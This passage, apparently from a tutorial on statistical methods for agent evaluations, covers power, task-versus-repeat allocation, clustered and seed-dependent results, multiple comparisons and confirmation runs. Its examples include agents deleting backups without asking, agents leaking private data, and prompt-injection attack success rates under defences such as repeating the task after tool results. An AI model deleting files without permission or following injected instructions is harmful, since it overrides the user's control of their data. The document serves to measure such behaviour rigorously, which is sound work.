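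Some papers publish the smallest difference they could detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often agents that operate a computer disclose private information, reports that it could detect a difference of 11.7 points with 117 cases per group and 17.2 points with 50, both at 80% power. These figures apply when the lower of the two rates is small. Near 50%, the smallest detectable differences rise to about 18 and 27 points. The paper sensibly treats its smallest subgroups, one of which has 18 cases, as descriptive.

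It also reports power above 0.997 for its main comparisons, calculated from the observed differences. These values add no information beyond the p-values, because power calculated this way is always high when the observed difference is large. A power calculation is informative when the difference is chosen independently of the data, for example as the smallest change that would matter to users.

The example closest to the backup task is *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tests how the prompt affects the safety of agents' tool calls. It compares six models under three prompt conditions, including a neutral one and one that reinforces safety. With about 252 runs per model and condition, the paper reports a smallest detectable difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. That many runs would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 25% in the rate of deleting a backup without asking, but not a fall from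 40% to 35%.

The 252 runs consist of 84 test cases with three runs each, and repeated runs of one case tend to agree. If the correlation between them is ρ, they carry about as much information as

252 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.5 this is 126, and near a rate of 50% the smallest detectable difference rises from 12 points to about 17. If the three runs always agreed, only 84 observations would remain and the figure would be 21 points. *Mind the GAP* addresses this by repeating its tests with one randomly chosen run per case. Of the 16 comparisons that had been significant, 13 remained so in all 100 random selections, including all six between the neutral and safety-reinforced prompts. The three that did not were the smallest effects.

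## Comparisons over many tasks, many behaviours and repeated looks

*Mind the GAP* ran 84 cases three times each, for 252 runs per condition. The same number of runs could have covered 252 cases once each or a single case 252 times. For a claim about a kind of task, spreading the runs over more tasks gives a more precise answer.

### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose A and B each attempt the same N tasks K times, and the researcher drew the tasks at random from the population of interest. On task i the two configurations have behaviour rates aᵢ and bᵢ, so the true difference is aᵢ − bᵢ. The observed difference dᵢ varies from task to task for two reasons. The true difference itself varies, with a variance we can call ω². In addition, K runs give only rough estimates of the two rates, which adds a variance of [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)] / K. If w is the average of the expression in square brackets,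 the mean of dᵢ over N independent tasks has the variance

Var(d̄) = (ω² + w / K) / N

The table shows the standard error of the average difference for several ways of allocating 500 runs per configuration. These illustrative figures use ω² = 0.04, which means that the true difference typically lies about 20 points above or below its average, and w = 0.225, the value for two configurations that each change 22.5% of their verdicts when repeated.

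| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 500 | 20.1 |

For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks is better than repeating the same ones, whatever the two variances are. If R = NK is the total number of runs per configuration, the variance equals (Kω² + w) / R, which increases with K when R is fixed.

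But the number of tasks is often limited. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6 points. With the same two variances, this takes the following numbers of runs.

| Tasks available | Runs per task | Total runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 208 or more | 1 | 208 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 40 | 21 | 840 |
| 31 or fewer | no number is enough | – |

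Repeating runs is also worthwhile when tasks are expensive to write. If preparing a task costs c times as much as running A and B on it once, the cheapest design has about √(c · w / ω²) runs per task. That is 7 or 8 runs if a new task costs as much as ten pairs of runs.

If the claim is only about the tasks at hand, such as a single folder, ω² drops out and the variance is w / (NK), so only the total number of runs matters.

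Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* applied this split of the variance to language models and recommended averaging over repeats, but did not measure how much averaging helps. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured this for many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 6 points without pairing their results by problem. Pairing them reduced it to 4 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem reduced it to 1 or 2.

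Averaging helps this much because w is usually much larger than ω². In one comparison of two models during training, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from task differences was about a sixth of that from repeated answers. At that ratio, running 100 tasks five times each is almost as precise as running 500 tasks once (a standard error of 2.3 points against 2.2, with w as before). But the ratio depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation came from repeated answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between tasks at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

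Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the standard error of the difference is close to √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the accuracy of either model. For 500 tasks and 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 points. His data cover only whether answers are correct. A new line in a prompt may affect a behaviour strongly on some tasks and not at all on others, which would make ω² larger than it is for accuracy.

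### Counting gains and losses

Suppose A and B each clean up 50 folders once. On 12 folders A deletes something without asking and B does not, on 4 it is the other way round, and on the remaining 34 both do the same. McNemar's test uses only the 16 folders where they differ. If the prompt made no difference on any folder, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

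2 · [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 0.077

so p is about 0.08, even though B deletes without asking on 16 percentage points fewer folders. With 12 against 3, p would be 0.035.

The test allows for ordinary variation between runs because chance differences tend to cancel. The 34 folders without a difference do not affect the p-value, but they belong in the estimate of the effect size.

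With several runs per task, a sign-flip test serves the same purpose. The researcher adds up the differences dᵢ, then reverses their signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With many tasks, a few thousand random combinations are enough.

### Tasks that rise and fall together

Both tests treat the tasks as independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks, such as bugs from the same software project, and a change in the prompt may help with most of a group or with none of it. If each group has m tasks and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

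1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 tasks from ten projects with ten tasks each, a correlation of only 0.1 within projects multiplies the variance by 1.9, which raises a standard error of 2.9 points to 4.0. This is the correlation of the differences between A and B, so a project that is equally hard for both doesn't cause the problem, because its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

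The remedy is to treat each group as one unit, for instance by adding up the differences within each project and testing the totals by flipping their signs. Bounite and Iklassov did this for the effect of sorting the tool list, using the ten scenarios in their benchmark as groups. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 7 only with the reverse-sorted one. A test that treats the cases as independent gives p = 0.0002. However, the success rate rose in six scenarios and fell in two, and the test on scenarios gives p = 0.41. The larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B was significant in both tests.

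The number of groups therefore limits what a comparison can show. With five groups, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06, however many tasks each group contains. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) compares ways of rewriting the documentation of 20 tools, with 344 tasks in total, and treats each tool as a group. In simulation, a comparison with 20 tools would detect a difference of 0.20 in relative cost only 54% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 39 tools.

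### Settings that affect every task at once

Results on different tasks can also vary together because the tasks share a detail of the run. In Agent Security Bench, a single hash seed sets the order of the tools in every case. Bounite and Iklassov found that the attack success rate had 1.7 times the variance across seeds that it would have if the cases were independent. They found a ratio of 0.9 when each case had its own random tool order, derived from a recorded key. They propose tests that do not assume the cases are independent.

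One test assumes that every verdict changed by a new seed shifts the measured effect of a defence in the same direction. The researcher runs each configuration under two seeds, counts the verdicts that differ, and attributes an effect to the defence only if it exceeds this worst-case shift under both seeds. In one comparison, a new seed changed 59 of an agent's 400 verdicts without a defence and 44 with the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. Each changed verdict can move a success rate by 1/400, so the worst-case shift was (59 + 44) / 400, or 25.8 points. The measured reductions were 4.5 and 1.8 points, too small to attribute to the defence. Another defence, a warning wrapped around the task, lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's success rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points. This effect passes the test because the worst-case shift for that comparison was 6.2 points.

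The test is strict enough to reject effects that are very probably real. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, which fell short of the test's threshold of 21.0, although that agent's rate without the defence varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds. The strictness makes sense when someone with an interest in the result could choose the detail, or when a detail pushes most cases the same way, as sorting the tool list did for Llama-3.1-8B. The test offers no guarantee against an untried detail that changes more verdicts than those the researcher tried.

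For smaller effects, the researcher can draw the details at random and use a randomization test. Suppose A and B each run through the whole benchmark six times, with a new key for the tool orders each time. If the difference between A and B has no effect, any six of the twelve scores could equally well have been A's. There are 924 ways to choose those six. The p-value is the share of those choices that give a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or 0.002. With four runs each, it is 0.029, the same as for four deletions against none in Fisher's test.

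Bounite and Iklassov measured the power of these tests by planting effects of known size. They randomly divided twelve runs of Llama-3.1-8B into two groups and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of effect.

| Planted effect (points) | Randomization test, six runs each | McNemar's test, one run each | Worst-case test, six runs each |
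|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The randomization test detected the 3-point effect in every repetition, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it in 29.5% of them. Much of that gap must come from the randomization test using six times as many runs. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across keys, so the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points between two single runs and 0.7 points between two averages of six. All the repetitions reuse the same twelve runs, so the percentages are only illustrative.

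Matched keys improve the comparison further. Both configurations run under the same keys, so each case has the same tool order in both, and the researcher compares the scores key by key. Without matching, one configuration may get more favourable tool orders by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate with no defence was 1.6 points higher under one set of six keys than under another. This gap reduced the measured effect of the sandwich defence from 4.8 points on matched keys to 3.2 on separate ones.

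The test for matched keys flips the signs of the key-by-key differences. With eight keys, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The same method works for the backup task if the researcher draws eight tool orders and runs both prompts under each.

### Comparing a configuration with itself

Measuring the noise floor with the same analysis directly checks all of these calculations. Huang did this for tool documentation. *SPRING-5* scores an agent by the number of tool calls it makes relative to the fewest possible, and counts a wrong answer as 25 calls. A rewrite of a tool's documentation conventionally counts as a win if it lowers the tool's score to 90% or less of its original value, and as harmful if it raises the score above 105%.

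Huang compared repeated evaluations of byte-identical documentation. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the ratio between two evaluations of the same tool was between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons. About 12% counted as wins and 19% as harmful, though the documentation had not changed. The API rejected a temperature setting, so these figures include variation from random sampling.

The result of a self-comparison depends on which tasks it includes. One way to avoid extra runs is to use only the tools whose documentation a rewriting method left unchanged. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this covered 11 of the 20 tools and suggested that identical text never produced a false win, but repeated runs on all 20 gave a false-win rate of 9.2%. Erratic results had prompted the methods to edit the other nine tools, so the 11 left unchanged were steadier, with about a fifth of the spread. A researcher who estimates noise only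 from folders on which A and B behaved alike would underestimate it for the same reason.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) ran an unchanged coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, then repeated this in a separate session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Over the eight runs of each task, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35.

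### Watching twenty behaviours

So far the comparison has concerned one behaviour. A researcher who reads the transcripts could also count how often each agent makes a backup, runs tests, apologises or opens the README. If A and B are identical and the researcher tests 20 independent behaviours at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The figure is lower if the behaviours tend to occur together, or if the counts are so small that the false-positive rate of Fisher's test is usually below the nominal 5%. It is higher if the researcher also tries several definitions of each behaviour, or several groups of tasks, and reports the one that stands out.

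The simplest remedy is to choose one behaviour before the runs and base the conclusion on it alone. If several matter equally, Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the behaviours are related. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four behaviours have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two differences are significant, but 0.03 exceeds 0.025, so the last two are not.

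When 20 behaviours are tested, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0025 to pass the correction for multiple comparisons. With ten runs of each configuration, a behaviour that never occurs in one configuration has to occur in at least eight runs of the other to reach that threshold, compared with five if it were the only behaviour tested. For larger samples, the correction nearly doubles the number of runs needed for 80% power. A randomization test with four runs of each configuration can never pass a correction for six comparisons, because it can't produce a p-value below 0.029.

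Nguyen used Holm's correction in an experiment on four differences in how software presents the conversation to a model. Three of them changed 85% to 90% of all requests. Each of the four variants, and the standard version, ran four times on 231 tasks, making 4,620 runs in total. Nguyen fixed the analysis plan before any results existed. The largest change was a fall of 2.1 points, with a p-value of 0.11 before correction and 0.44 after it. Nguyen calls this "not evidence of no effect" and reports that the experiment could not exclude effects between a loss of 5.1 points and a gain of 3.5.

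Planning to measure more than one behaviour is still worthwhile, because a rate can improve for the wrong reason. The warning that protected Mistral-Nemo-12B so well also cut the share of cases in which the model called any tool from 94.6% to 40.8%, and 76 of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped ended without a tool call. Similarly, "Work carefully" could reduce deletions by making the agent give up on the folder. The behaviours named beforehand should therefore include whether the agent still does its job.

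### Adding runs until the result is significant

Fisher's test gave p = 0.07 for 7 deletions in ten runs of A against 2 in ten of B. If the researcher keeps adding five runs of each and testing again until p falls below 0.05, every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. With large, equal batches and no real difference, the chance of ever seeing p < 0.05 is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely.

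Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this, as does dividing the 5% among a fixed number of looks, for example by testing five times at the 1% level. Stopping early because the result looks hopeless does not add false alarms.

A sequential test goes further and lets the researcher look after every run. One version runs A and B in pairs and ignores the pairs in which both do the same. Suppose n pairs remain, and A alone shows the behaviour in a of them. If A and B have the same rate, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, so the exact sequence of outcomes had a probability of 1/2ⁿ. If instead every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, that sequence had an average probability of 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, a)]. The ratio of the two is

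E = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) · C(n, a)]

and the researcher declares a difference once E reaches 20. When there is no difference, E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often anyone looks.

This freedom reduces power somewhat. If all the differing pairs go the same way, E first reaches 20 at the eighth pair (2⁸/9 = 28), while a test with a fixed number of pairs needs only six. With 16 differing pairs, the sequential test needs a split of 14 to 2 and the fixed test needs 13 to 3. The 12-to-4 split gives E = 2.1, which is very little evidence.

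Removing data after seeing the results is even more damaging than adding it. Nguyen simulated a strict rule for accepting a new version of an agent. When the tasks were similar and the new version had no real effect, it passed at most 1.9% of the time. When the simulated researcher dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, it passed 32% of the time with 72 tasks and 41% with 200.

### Confirming a result on new runs

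Exploring is harmless if the findings are then tested on new runs. Nguyen did this three times while trying to improve a small coding agent for a competition. Each attempt began with a screen, in which the unchanged agent and two or five variants ran twice on 48 tasks. The variant with the most solved runs was then compared with the unchanged agent on tasks that were not in the screen. To pass, it had to gain at least 3.45 points with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, in a test that treated software projects as groups.

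| What the variants changed | Lead in the screen (points) | Gain on new tasks (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | +6.2 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| How the agent edits files | +1.0 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
| An added sub-agent step | +5.2 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

None of the three leads was confirmed, and selection alone can produce leads like these. The score of one variant in a screen had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the best of five variants that are no better than the original would lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. All five variants of the prompt were ahead in their screen, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all compared with a single baseline score, which was the lowest of the three that the unchanged agent got on those tasks.

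The sub-agent step may well be a real improvement. The version with it succeeded in 118 runs and the version without it in 97, a gap of 2.9 standard deviations if we count only the variation between runs, so the two versions very probably differ on those 128 tasks. But most of the gain came from three projects, which contain 27 of the tasks, so the evidence that it would carry over to other projects is weaker. Nguyen estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a gain of the required size only about half the time. AI agents wrote the paper's analyses and text, but the paper comes with the results of every run, so others can check the counts.

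An effect can also survive a new test. The sandwich defence had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate under each of eight matched keys, by 4.6 points on average. Bounite and Iklassov treated this result as exploratory because they had extended their experiment in stages. They then specified a test in advance with eight new keys, and the rate fell under all eight, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction). This confirms the effect on the same 400 cases, but a claim about other attacks would need new cases.

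### A short protocol

To compare A and B on clean-up tasks, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the population of tasks, the behaviour, how the grader will recognise it, and the smallest difference that would matter. Include a measure of whether the agent still completes the job.
2. Run A twice on a few dozen of the tasks. The share of verdicts that change gives a rough value for w, and the transcripts will expose broken tools and unreliable grading.
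3. Calculate the number of tasks and repeats, with an allowance for groups of similar tasks and for the number of behaviours. Fix the test and the times at which anyone will look at the results.
4. Run A and B alternately on the same tasks, from fresh copies of the files. Use the same tool order for both within a pair and a new one for each repeat. Save every trajectory, and give runs that never reached the model a verdict of their own.
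5. Carry out the planned test before exploring anything else in the transcripts.
6. Test any surprising difference with new runs of both configurations, on new tasks if the claim is about more than the old ones. Estimate its size from the new runs alone, since selection has probably inflated the original figure.

The write-up should give both configurations in full, including the model version and the temperature that actually took effect. It should also state how the researcher chose the tasks, how many runs each task had, how often repeated runs of A disagreed, and how many runs produced no measurement. The number of behaviours, prompts and interim looks matters as much as the p-value, and so does whether the researcher named the behaviour beforehand. Including the verdicts for each task lets others repeat the analysis with different groups.

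The main result can still be short, as in this example: "We ran A and B once on each of 208 folders. A alone deleted files without asking on 44 folders, and B alone did so on 20. A's rate was 11.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 4 to 19, McNemar p = 0.004)."
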